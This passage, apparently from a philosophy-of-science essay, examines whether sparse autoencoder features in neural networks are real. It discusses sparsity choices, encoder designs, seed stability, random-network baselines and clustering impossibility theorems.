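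This standard favours Matryoshka dictionaries, though, because first letters are the kind of broad, common feature that nesting protects. Bussmann and colleagues also tested their method on a model trained on chess games, where the state of the board provides a list of features the model could be tracking. Matryoshka dictionaries recovered those features about as well as other designs when few latents were active, and somewhat worse when many were. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the decline is partly due to the model's small activation vectors, which have 512 numbers. Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka latents also falls as width increases. The new objective has repaired one fault, but that is not evidence that the remaining latents match the network's features.

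The repair both supports perspectival realism and restricts it. It supports the view because a probe, an intervention and a differently trained dictionary all point to the S direction, which therefore meets the test of being found again from another vantage point. But the S latent with a gap is worse than the S latent without one, so not every dictionary can be right from its own vantage point. Width, sparsity and objective can all be part of a vantage point, but some choices of them produce descriptions that fail even at their own level of detail. The perspectival realist has to limit her claim to the descriptions that succeed at that level, and to accept that their success depends on the network, not the vantage point.

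Researchers could directly test the sceptic's worry about built-in hierarchies by training Matryoshka and Tree autoencoders on synthetic vectors made from independent features, with no general feature among them. If the dictionaries still produced general latents with plausible special cases, a hierarchy found in a language model would need much more evidence from probes and interventions than anyone has yet collected outside the first-letter task.

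## Which choices besides width shape a decomposition

Absorption makes some dictionaries worse than others, so a perspectival realist cannot treat every part of a vantage point as a free choice. Besides width and the training objective, a researcher chooses a sparsity level, an encoder, training data, a layer, a measure of reconstruction error and a threshold for counting two latents as the same, and some of these choices may have a right answer.

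### Too few active latents

Researchers usually treat sparsity as a trade-off in which fewer active latents make a description easier to read but less accurate. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that there is a correct number of active latents, and that a dictionary learns the wrong directions if it uses fewer.

The researchers generated vectors from five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so that two were present on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of two active latents recovered all five. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution but allowed it an average of only 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each acquired part of the first feature's direction.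 When the first feature was negatively correlated with the others, their latents acquired a negative amount of its direction. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two subjects rarely occur together.

A short calculation shows why this happens. Let features *i* and *j* have perpendicular directions of length 1 and strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$. Suppose that both are present, but the limit leaves room only for the latent for *i*. If that latent tilts by a small amount ε towards *j*, the squared error becomes

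$$\frac{(m_j-\varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2} \approx m_j^2 - 2\varepsilon\, m_i m_j$$

On other inputs the tilt adds error only in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt always reduces the total error. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local optimum if some inputs contain more features than the limit allows.

This proof omits the autoencoder's constant offset and implies that any two features that occur together should mix, but uncorrelated features did not mix in the experiments. This may be because a learned offset already supplies the average amount of a missing feature, so a tilt helps only if that feature is more or less common than usual when the latent is active.

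In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were present on average. When the researchers allowed only five active latents, every latent mixed several features. With 18, some latents were mixed but many were still correct. The dictionary trained with five active latents had an average squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct directions under the same limit, so a researcher who chose between the two by this error would have rejected the correct dictionary. Starting with too few active latents was also hard to correct later. Raising the number from 2 to 11 during training left many latents wrong, while lowering it from 20 to 11 still gave the correct features.

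For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for an indirect sign of mixing. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions become less perpendicular. They averaged the absolute cosine over all pairs of latents, and in the toy model this average was lowest at the correct sparsity. They then trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The average rose sharply once fewer than about 200 latents were active. Across more than 100 tasks, simple classifiers that used only a few latents also did best with dictionaries that had about 200 active latents. Most of the published dictionaries they checked had fewer than 100.

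The average cosine is a poor guide to splitting, however. If every latent in such a dictionary belonged to a tight cluster of ten, with cosines of 0.8 between its members, each latent would have nine close neighbours among 32,767 others. This would raise the average by only about 0.0002, whereas random directions in 2,000 dimensions average about 0.018. A dictionary could therefore have a low average cosine and still be full of split latents.

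### What each encoder can isolate

The encoder determines which sets of inputs a latent can pick out. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares ReLU and TopK with a third common design, JumpReLU, in which a latent is active only when its score exceeds a threshold learned for that latent.

Suppose that a network represents pain along one direction, with mild pain at 1, moderate pain at 2 and severe pain at 3. A ReLU latent is active only on one side of a flat boundary, so it can respond to severe pain alone, or to moderate and severe pain together, but never to moderate pain alone. JumpReLU has the same limitation, because its threshold only moves the boundary. TopK keeps only the k latents with the highest scores, so a latent can respond to moderate pain alone if enough others have higher scores for mild and severe pain.

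Competition can also keep a latent inactive on an input that would otherwise activate it, which Zhang and colleagues call rank interference. TopK uses the same number of latents for every input, although some concepts may vary in many more dimensions than others. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that ReLU and JumpReLU assume that a flat boundary can separate concepts, while TopK assumes that concepts differ in angle and have the same number of dimensions.

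One test of this used clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents perfectly identified a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but their F1 scores never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster that no line could separate. Another test used five clusters that ranged from 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of the variance in a cluster only when the number of active latents exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, whereas the other encoders activated more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

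The researchers then designed an encoder, SpaDE, without these limitations. Each latent has a location in activation space and responds to nearby inputs, and the latents' activities always add up to 1. Apart from the offset, a reconstruction is therefore a weighted average of points. Bhalla and colleagues describe the general contrast as treating a concept as a direction versus treating it as a point. SpaDE identified both two-dimensional clusters perfectly, but it also seemed to divide another cluster in two. An encoder that suits the data better can therefore still split a concept.

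These tests show what each encoder can miss, but the researchers built the clusters to violate the encoders' assumptions. Evidence from DINOv2, a trained vision model, is more relevant to real networks. With 200 latents and images from ten classes, SpaDE's best latents matched the classes more closely than the other encoders' did, and matched a few classes perfectly, such as French horns and petrol pumps. SpaDE also assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and its designers do not claim it is the best encoder for every case. They studied only concepts that exclude each other, whereas several features are usually present at once in a language model.

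*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports little difference between encoder designs in image classification. The two findings are compatible, because a classifier that combines many latents can do well regardless of how the information is distributed among them.

### Data, layer and measurement

Training data determine which activation vectors a dictionary has to describe. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained JumpReLU dictionaries on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, and compared them with general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries of the same size for the same layer of Gemma 2. The medical dictionaries explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance and had latents for subjects such as infectious mononucleosis and taste sensations. A linear function of the activation vector also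 predicted less of their reconstruction error, which suggests that they missed fewer ordinary directions.

O'Neill and colleagues argue that a general dictionary uses its limited capacity on patterns common across domains, while a medical one can use that capacity for medicine. But part of the gain may come from how uniform the examples were. About 94% were multiple-choice questions from a single collection, and the researchers put every example into the same format, so the dictionaries needed fewer latents for differences in layout. Their widest dictionary also had about one latent for every 47 training tokens, so many of its latents could fit particular questions. However, Peng and colleagues found substantial overlap between dictionaries trained on different collections, so changing the data changes only part of a dictionary.

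The choice of layer changes what the dictionary describes. Layers 5 and 20 of a model have different activation vectors, and a feature may be present at only one of them because of what the model computes in between. Dictionaries for different layers can therefore contain different features without contradicting each other.

The usual measure of reconstruction error, squared distance, counts every difference by its size, whether or not later layers use it. An alternative is to put the reconstruction back into the model and see how much worse its predictions become. O'Neill and colleagues use a common version of this measure, called loss recovered:

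$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here *L* is the model's average prediction loss, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation vector. Suppose the loss is 2 for the intact model, 2.5 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros. The score is 95%, which sounds nearly perfect although the predictions have become noticeably worse. Loss recovered reflects what the network uses better than squared distance does, but neither measure can distinguish the six latents for coloured shapes from the nine, because both sets give the same reconstructions.

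The similarity threshold affects only the comparison between dictionaries, but it can greatly change the conclusion. When Peng and colleagues lowered it from 0.7 to 0.5, the number of latents shared by their two embedding models rose from about 11,000 to about 27,000, or from 8% to 21% of the dictionary.

### Three kinds of choice

A choice has a *correct value* if facts about the network make some settings wrong, regardless of what the researcher wants to know. It *depends on purpose* if several settings describe the network accurately and the best one depends on what the researcher wants to know. It is *arbitrary* if neither the network nor any purpose gives a reason to prefer one setting over another.

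There is a correct choice of encoder, at least for a given concept. If a network represents moderate pain as a middle stretch of a line, a ReLU encoder cannot give it a latent of its own, whatever the researcher's purpose. Different concepts in one network may need different encoders, but that depends on the network, not on anyone's interests. There is also a correct error measure if the researcher wants to describe what the network computes with. Squared distance can be the wrong measure for this aim because it can give weight to differences that the network ignores.

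The best choice of training data and layer depends on the dictionary's purpose. A hospital that wants to know how a model handles diagnoses has good reason to train a dictionary on medical text, and a researcher who studies the last steps of a computation has good reason to choose a late layer. The best width seems to depend on purpose too, since no width in the GPT-2 experiments was best for every task.

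The similarity threshold is arbitrary in most of its uses. Peng and colleagues chose 0.7 because earlier researchers had used it. A narrower task, such as deciding whether adding a latent to a dictionary will reduce its error, can provide a reason to choose a particular threshold, but there is no comparable reason when researchers count the features two dictionaries share. The random starting point of training is also arbitrary.

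These distinctions matter because only a choice made to serve a purpose can support the claim that features are interest-relative. If a setting is wrong, the features it produces are mistakes, whatever anyone's interests are. If a setting is arbitrary and the result changes with it, that is a reason to trust the result less, not a reason to think it depends on anyone's interests.

A choice made for a purpose may still give little support to interest-relativity. The choice of layer gives none, because it determines only which activations a researcher studies. The choice of training data gives some support only if a dictionary trained on medical text divides up that text differently from a general dictionary large enough to capture the same detail. If both contained the same medical latents, the choice of data would determine only which subject the dictionary covers. Width supports interest-relativity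 most directly, because changing it can change the features while the activation vectors stay the same.

A choice can also depend on the analyst's purpose, within limits set by the network. Greenspan and colleagues distinguish the finest detail a network has learned from the cutoffs an analyst imposes, such as a dictionary's size. They think an analyst may choose a coarser description than the network's own, but should not look for finer detail than the network has learned. If they are right, even a dictionary's width can be set too high.

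### Is there a correct sparsity level?

Sparsity is the hardest choice to classify. In the atomic theory of Peng and colleagues, the number of atoms present in an input is a fact about the network, so the sparsity level has a correct value. A pragmatist would say the right level depends on the purpose, because someone who has to read a description may want five active latents, while an engineer who needs an accurate reconstruction may want 500.

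The toy experiments support the atomic theory, though only by showing what follows if there is a fixed list of features. In them, JumpReLU autoencoders settled close to the correct level over a wide range of penalty strengths. For language models, the main evidence is that the average cosine and the classifiers' accuracy both pointed to about 200 active latents. The classifiers' accuracy alone would prove little, since a pragmatist also expects some level to be best for classification. The average cosine uses no labels or task, so its agreement with the classifiers is harder for her to explain. But the dictionaries for both models had the same width and source of training text, which may be partly why both models gave a figure of about 200.

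The correct level of sparsity, if there is one, depends on width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dictionaries of 25 latents on their 50-feature data. A dictionary that narrow should leave out the rarer features. On average, 7.6 of the 25 most common features were present at once, compared with 11 of all 50. The latents were cleanest when about 7.6 were active at once, although even then they contained some of the omitted features. This dependence on width may also be why Peng and colleagues' narrower dictionaries became less stable with 128 active latents. A perspectival realist can therefore choose the width to suit a purpose and still hold that the network determines the correct sparsity for that width.

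There may also be no single sparsity level that is right for a whole dictionary. At 750 active latents, some of the latents for Gemma seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the level was too low for some and too high for others. Similarly, Hindupur and colleagues found that in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, the best sparsity level for ReLU and JumpReLU encoders differed between parts of speech. This is evidence against a single correct level, but it doesn't support the pragmatist much, because the best level varied with the concept and not with the purpose.

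A better test would keep the network, layer and training text fixed, vary sparsity at several widths, and score every dictionary on tasks that differ as much as possible, such as finding texts on a subject, steering the model's output and predicting what happens when a latent is removed. If the atomic theory is right, roughly the same level should work best for every task at a given width. That level should rise with width, but more and more slowly, because each additional atom is rarer than the last. If the pragmatist is right, the best level should differ clearly between tasks, even for the same concepts. Plotting the results from each of the 100 or more classification tasks separately could give an early indication, although classification is only one kind of purpose.

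Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports a lower limit better than an exact value. For layer 5 of Gemma, the average cosine rose steeply at low levels but was nearly flat over a wide range above them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the average cosine mainly to rule out levels that are clearly wrong. Peng and colleagues also found in simulations that the level matters but need not be exact. Within the flat range, researchers could reasonably choose a level to suit their purpose.

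Below that range, the pragmatist's best argument for training with few active latents is that people need short descriptions, but a researcher can meet that need by displaying fewer latents instead. For example, she can train a dictionary with 200 active latents and show the reader only the five strongest on each token. This description would be as short as one from a dictionary trained with five active latents, but its latents would be cleaner, while the other dictionary's would be mixtures.

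## Which features survive a change of dictionary

A perspectival realist counts a feature as real if researchers could find it again from other vantage points. The simplest test is to train the same dictionary twice, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. No purpose favours one seed over another, so any difference between the two dictionaries is noise and cannot reflect anyone's interests. This noise is the baseline for other comparisons. If changing the seed replaces half of the latents, and changing the dictionary's width also replaces half, the new width may have made no substantive difference.

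### Same text, different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same text in the same order. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents. They paired the latents one to one and called a latent shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, the figure was 30% with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents.

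They then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia 160M. About 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). So some latents must be far more reproducible than others.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent, they recorded the share of the other 95 runs that contained a similar decoder direction. The average was about 75%, but few latents were near it. Most recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none. The researchers call a latent *stable* if it recurs in at least 95% of runs and *unstable* if it recurs in at most 5%.

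In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used only three seeds for most of their work and required a feature to have a match in both of the other runs.

| Source | Model | Width | Test | Latents that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | match in one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | match in one other run | 42% |
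| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70m | 8,192 | match in both of two other runs | 64% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | match in at least 95% of 95 other runs | 45% or 52% |

(The paper on GPT-2 gives both figures for what appears to be the same setting.) These percentages are hard to compare because both the models and the tests differ. A latent with a 75% chance of recurring in each other run would pass the test with two other runs 56% of the time, but almost never the test with 95. Paulo and Belrose's test is strict in another way, since it also compares encoder directions.

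A latent that fails to recur in another run can still respond to something specific. One of Paulo and Belrose's unmatched latents responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. Its partner in the other run, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. A dictionary has a limited number of latents, and two runs may use them for different distinctions that are both present in the activations. The perspectival realist can accept this, because she asks whether researchers could find a feature again, not whether every run contains it. But the more she relies on what researchers could find rather than what they did find, the less a failed match counts as evidence against her view.

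The stable and unstable latents in GPT-2 also differ in content. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responds to words that start with "wr", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Unstable latents are also active less than half as often as stable ones, which fits Peng and colleagues' principle that dictionaries recover the most common features first.

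### Reproducible and correct

Dictionaries become less reproducible when more latents can be active at once. In GPT-2, the stable share fell from 62% with 32 active latents to 50% with 80. In Pythia-70m, it fell from 64% with 64 active latents to 56% with 128 and 3% with 256. Most latents in that last dictionary never became active, but only about 16% of the rest were stable. A geometric limit may contribute, because Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem requires any 2*K* directions to be linearly independent, where *K* is the number of active latents. Pythia-70m's activation vectors have 512 dimensions, so *K* can be at most 256.

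The trend seems to conflict with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's argument that most dictionaries have too few active latents. If they are right, we might expect separate runs to agree more as the number rises towards its correct value. But in their toy experiments, dictionaries with too few active latents learned mixtures of features, so separate runs could agree because they all learn the same mixtures.

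The choice of penalty raises the same problem. With an L1 penalty and a similar number of active latents, 81% of the latents in GPT-2 were stable and only 0.3% unstable, although the dictionary explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 dictionaries more reproducible, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that another group found TopK dictionaries more consistent. Even if L1 dictionaries agree more, the L1 penalty rewards combined latents, such as one for blue squares, so every run has the same incentive to learn them.

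A proposed cure for instability shows how agreement can mislead. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, worked with vision models and required each decoder direction to be a weighted average of points from the data. In practice, these points were the centres of clusters of activation vectors. If the rows of *C* are the cluster centres, the dictionary is

$$D = WC$$

where the weights in each row of *W* are nonnegative and add up to 1. A relaxed version lets the directions move slightly away from these averages. On DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the average cosine between matched latents from 0.54 to 0.93, with almost no loss of accuracy. (An average of 0.54 does not mean that 54% of the latents recur. If every pair had a cosine of 0.54, none would pass a threshold of 0.7.)

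However, Brzozowski and Chung found that all the archetypal runs began with the same cluster centres and the same weights, so the distance between their dictionaries was zero before training started. When they gave archetypal dictionaries for Pythia 160M different starting points, the runs moved closer together, but more slowly than ordinary TopK runs. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a latent to its nearest counterpart (1 minus the cosine) was about 0.35 for archetypal dictionaries and 0.17 for ordinary ones.

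Brzozowski and Chung distinguish *stability*, which is agreement at the end of training, from *stabilisation*, which is movement towards agreement from different starting points. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data and the objective lead to a common solution. They ran stability experiments on Pythia 160M and DINOv2. Their criticism shows that the agreement reported for the archetypal method could have come from the starting point alone, though they leave open whether the method has other benefits.

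Cosines can also exaggerate agreement when all the activation vectors share a large average component, because any two directions that contain this component look alike. In Pythia 160M, the average cosine between different cluster centres was 0.36, but it fell to almost zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average vector.

### When the plane recurs but the latents do not

An unstable latent may belong to a structure that every run finds but describes with different directions. Suppose that some activations fill a plane. One run places three latents there at 0°, 120° and 240°, which is enough to reconstruct every point, and another places them at 60°, 180° and 300°. The highest cosine between a latent in one run and a latent in the other is 0.5, so a researcher who compares latents would conclude that nothing recurred. But for three directions **a**₁, **a**₂ and **a**₃ of length 1,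 spaced like this at any starting angle, the matrix

$$P = \tfrac{2}{3}\left(\mathbf{a}_1\mathbf{a}_1^{T} + \mathbf{a}_2\mathbf{a}_2^{T} + \mathbf{a}_3\mathbf{a}_3^{T}\right)$$

is the same. It projects any vector onto the plane, so both runs have found the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic 32-dimensional vectors generated from 100 known features. Of these features, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the plane itself was more consistent across runs than chance would predict.

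In GPT-2, the unstable latents also occupy fewer dimensions than the stable ones. In sets of equal size, the effective number of dimensions was 59% to 65% of the activation space's 768 for unstable latents and about 80% for stable ones. The main directions of the unstable set in one run described the unstable sets of other runs almost as well as those sets' own main directions did. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents in one run worked nearly as well in another.

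These findings suggest that if a plane recurs across dictionaries but the latents in it do not, a realist should claim that the plane exists and that the activations vary within it. If interventions support it, she can add that the model's output depends on a vector's position in the plane. The individual latents are then a choice of axes, much like the choice of zero longitude, which doesn't affect the shape of the Earth. This fits realism about phenomena better than realism about entities, since the claim concerns a regular dependency rather than a list of things.

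The claim is more informative when the subspace is small. It is quite informative for the rings of weekdays and months, because a plane is a tiny part of the space and interventions along the ring change the model's answers. It gives little information about GPT-2's unstable latents, because their effective number of dimensions is at least 450 out of 768, and even a random direction has, on average, about 59% of its squared length in any 450-dimensional subspace. Runs should also agree somewhat because they all fit the same activation vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent comes from a choice of axes.

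### Crowded latents recur more

Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours in their own dictionary were more likely to recur in other runs. They had expected these latents to be the least stable, because crowding might give training more freedom to rotate them. They measured a latent's *neighbor crowding* as its average cosine with the ten most similar latents in its dictionary. Crowding predicted stability better than any of the other five statistics they tried, including how often a latent was active. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for frequency.

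A latent in a crowded region could pass the test by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart, so the researchers compared when the latents were active. The activity of a stable latent and its best match had a median correlation of 0.90, while the correlation with the second-best match was at most 0.03. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. The matches therefore recover individual latents, not just a direction in a shared subspace.

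This is compatible with the result on subspaces, because crowded latents can share one component and still differ in many independent dimensions. In the calculation with a shared part and three smaller ones, the base64 latents have cosines of 0.8 with each other, but no rotation turns them into another set that works as well when only one is active at a time. Latents in a flat plane can be rotated into such a set.

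Split latents form tight clusters, so they are probably among the more crowded ones, and the finding suggests they may recur more often than isolated latents. This is only an inference, because Lim and colleagues did not track which latents came from splits. If it is right, many splits are not due to chance in the starting weights, though the objective could still produce them.

### Robustness and independence

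Philosophers of biology have long discussed when agreement between methods is evidence of truth. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), Richard Levins argued that scientists should compare several models with different simplifications, because a result the models agree on probably does not depend on any one simplification. William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurement in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), treating detection by several independent methods as a mark of what is real. He also warned that agreement can mislead when the methods share a hidden source of error. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober developed this objection in 1993, arguing that unless we know at least one of the models is true, their agreement may reflect an assumption they all share.

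A small calculation shows how much independence matters. Let *r* be the chance that a latent recurs in a new run if it matches something in the network, and *s* the chance that it recurs if it does not. If the runs are independent given each hypothesis, *n* recurrences multiply the odds that the latent is real by

$$\left(\frac{r}{s}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose that *r*, the probability that a genuine latent recurs, is 0.9. If spurious latents depend on the random seed and *s*, the probability that one recurs, is 0.3, then five recurrences multiply the odds that a latent is genuine by 243. If the training objective produces the spurious latents, *s* may also be 0.9, and then no number of recurrences changes the odds.

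Changing only the seed therefore tests only whether a latent is an accident of the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all kept the order of the training data fixed too, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes runs easier to match. The nine latents for coloured shapes would easily pass such a test, since combining colour and shape improves sparsity equally in every run. Changing from TopK to an L1 penalty is a somewhat harder test, but both reward accurate reconstruction from few latents. Testing whether a latent persists across widths has the same weakness.

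Comparing dictionaries of different networks is a more independent test of whether features survive. The directions of two networks are not comparable, so researchers usually compare which texts activate each latent. By this measure, the two embedding models that Peng and colleagues studied shared only a minority of their latents. Lim and colleagues cite Lan and colleagues (2024), who found similar feature spaces in different language models, especially in the middle layers. They also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that much of the apparent global similarity between networks disappears after calibration, but similarity in which inputs are close neighbours remains. Like subspaces, relations among features or inputs may recur more reliably than individual latents.

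A match between networks makes it less likely that a latent is an accident of one network's training. But the match could also arise because both networks were trained on text with the same regularities. A missing match proves little, because networks can differ in what they have learned. A realist about one network's features need not claim that other networks share them.

### Networks that have learned nothing

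Random networks help separate what a network has learned from what is already in the text. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) is a later version of the paper on random transformers mentioned earlier. The researchers replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained TopK autoencoders on the resulting activations. For 100 latents per dictionary, a language model described what activated each latent, then used the description to recognise new cases. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters, but were further apart in small models. When the researchers instead gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

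They suggest two possible explanations and leave open which one matters more. Random layers may preserve sparse structure that is already in their input, or they may strengthen or even create it. A short calculation shows how a layer could preserve it. Suppose that the input to a layer is **x** = *D***z**, where **z** is a sparse list of causes. After multiplication by a random matrix *W*, it becomes

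$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

A random network represents the same causes along new directions, and they remain just as sparse, so an autoencoder can find latents that people understand even though the network has learned nothing. The latents of random networks tended to respond to only a few different tokens. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to more varied tokens, which suggests more abstract features, but the interpretability scores did not show this difference.

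This result concerns interpretability, so it does not by itself show that stable latents only reflect the data. Gerasimov and colleagues tested stability directly by training the same autoencoders on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, a large share of the trained model's latents were stable, but almost none of the random copy's were. Many of the random copy's latents still had high interpretability scores. Stability is therefore better evidence than interpretability that a latent depends on something the model learned.

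The random network's instability may have another explanation, however. GPT-2 has about 50,000 different tokens, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents cannot give each its own. If a random network offers little structure beyond individual tokens, each run may learn latents for different tokens. The instability would then come from the dictionary being too small, and the contrast would show that training creates common structure, but not that the trained network uses each stable latent. For example, the network that draws animals could have a stable "giraffe" latent that its later layers never use as a unit.

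### Removing stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much the model depends on each group. They removed random sets of stable or unstable latents from the reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much its next-token predictions worsened. Because unstable latents are active less often, they removed four for every stable one. Going by average frequencies, the removed unstable latents were active about 1.6 times as often in total as the removed stable ones. Removing them still damaged the predictions and the reconstruction much less than removing stable latents did. The stable latents therefore carry most of the information the model uses for prediction.

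This supports a modest realism about stable latents as a group. It does not show that each one is a variable in the model's computation, because removing any large part of the activation vector could harm predictions. Nor does it show that the subspace of the unstable latents is unimportant, because stable latents can also have components in that subspace, and these remained in place. A rare ability might also depend on an unstable latent that has little effect on average loss.

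Unstable latents can also be useful for reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, built a dictionary from those that recurred most often and trained it briefly. It was about as accurate as an ordinary dictionary, and its latents were more reproducible. But during that training some latents moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests these directions help reduce reconstruction error.

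To support realism about a single latent, a researcher would have to show that removing it changes the model's output as expected from its meaning, and that removing its counterpart in another dictionary has the same effect. Lim and colleagues note that matching activity is not enough, because two latents can respond to the same texts and play different causal roles. To test a subspace, the researcher would move the activation vector within the shared plane and compare the effects, without using either run's latents as axes. The first-letter experiments of Chanin and colleagues come close to this standard because they combined a probe trained without a dictionary with an intervention on the model's spelling. They therefore provide evidence for the S direction that training more dictionaries with new seeds could not.

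## What clustering teaches about a true number of features

Statisticians have long faced a similar problem in *clustering*, which means sorting data points into groups of similar points. Biologists, for example, cluster cells to find cell types, and usually have to decide how many types there are. As with dictionary width, more clusters can always fit the data at least as well as fewer. Several theorems bear on whether one number is correct, and parts of them apply to dictionaries.

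### Three conditions that conflict

Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered rules that take the distances between points and return a division into groups. He set three conditions for such a rule:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same positive number does not change the groups, so it makes no difference whether the distances are in metres or feet.
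- *Richness*: every possible division is the result for some set of distances.
- *Consistency*: if points in the same group move closer together and points in different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

Each condition seems harmless, but Kleinberg proved that no rule can meet all three. A short argument shows why. By richness, there are distances $d_1$ for which the rule puts every point in a group of its own, and distances $d_0$ for which it puts all the points in one group. Multiply $d_0$ by a number α large enough that, for every pair of points *i* and *j*,

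$$\alpha\, d_0(i,j) \ge d_1(i,j)$$

Going from $d_1$ to these new distances only moves points in different groups further apart, so by consistency every point must still be in its own group. But the new distances are also $d_0$ scaled up, so by scale invariance all the points must be in one group.

Any two of the conditions are compatible. Kleinberg showed this with single linkage, a method that repeatedly joins the two nearest groups. If it stops at a fixed number of groups, it violates richness. If it stops once the nearest groups are more than a fixed distance apart, it violates scale invariance. If that distance is instead a fixed fraction of the largest distance in the data, it violates consistency. Dictionary training involves similar choices. A researcher who sets the width fixes the number of latents directly. Dorrell's stopping point for L1 dictionaries works like a fixed distance,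 because the penalty determines how large an error has to be before another latent is worth adding. If the activation vectors were ten times as long and the penalty stayed the same, a dictionary could use more latents.

Consistency is the easiest of the three conditions to reject. Suppose four evenly spaced points form one group, then draw together into two tight pairs. No distance has grown, so consistency requires the points to remain one group, but two groups now seem at least as natural. *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering* (2024) reports that some rules satisfy the other two conditions and a weaker form of consistency that lets groups split or merge as the points move. The original three conditions are also compatible if the number of groups is fixed in advance and richness covers only divisions into that number. *Wide Gaps and Clustering Axioms* (2023) shows that all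 three can hold for data whose groups are very far apart.

Kleinberg's theorem is about clustering rules that have to work on all possible data. It does not show that a particular set of points, or a particular network, lacks a correct number of groups.

### Whether the aim fixes the answer

Von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon (2012), in *Clustering*, argue that nobody can judge a clustering method without knowing why someone is clustering the data and how they will use the result. They conclude that clustering should not be treated as a mathematical problem independent of its use.

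Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, gives an example in which several cluster counts are correct at once. He mixes five two-dimensional normal distributions. The resulting distribution has five components but only four peaks, because two of the components share a centre. With a suitable density cutoff, it has three separate regions of high density. A researcher could reasonably count five, four or three clusters, depending on what she means by a cluster. The count remains ambiguous even though Hennig knows the distribution exactly.

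The aim of the clustering helps to choose between these meanings. If users of an image database will see one picture from each group, every image should be close to the centre of its group. A biologist who wants to identify species must allow for species whose members vary greatly in size or live far apart, so she should avoid methods that heavily penalise large distances within a group. These requirements can conflict, because a connected region of high density may be long and thin, with its ends far apart.

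The researcher's aim determines what counts as a cluster, and the number of clusters then depends on the data. Hennig distinguishes *realist* aims, such as finding species, from *constructive* ones, such as dividing customers into convenient groups whether or not real divisions exist between them. Even with a realist aim, a researcher has to decide which real structure to look for, since the same people can be grouped by occupation, wealth or education. Hennig reports from his advisory work that researchers often realize they specified the wrong kind of cluster only after seeing the results.

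Hennig is a constructivist who is more pessimistic than a perspectival realist about our access to an observer-independent world. He combines this with Hasok Chang's view of reality as whatever is not subject to our will. A perspectival realist can accept his account of aims without accepting the rest of his view. For example, a biologist who defines species by interbreeding does not choose which animals interbreed.

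### When there is a true number

The best case for a true number is a *finite mixture*, in which the data really do come from a definite number of sources. Each data point comes from one of *k* components, chosen at random with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_k$, so the overall distribution is

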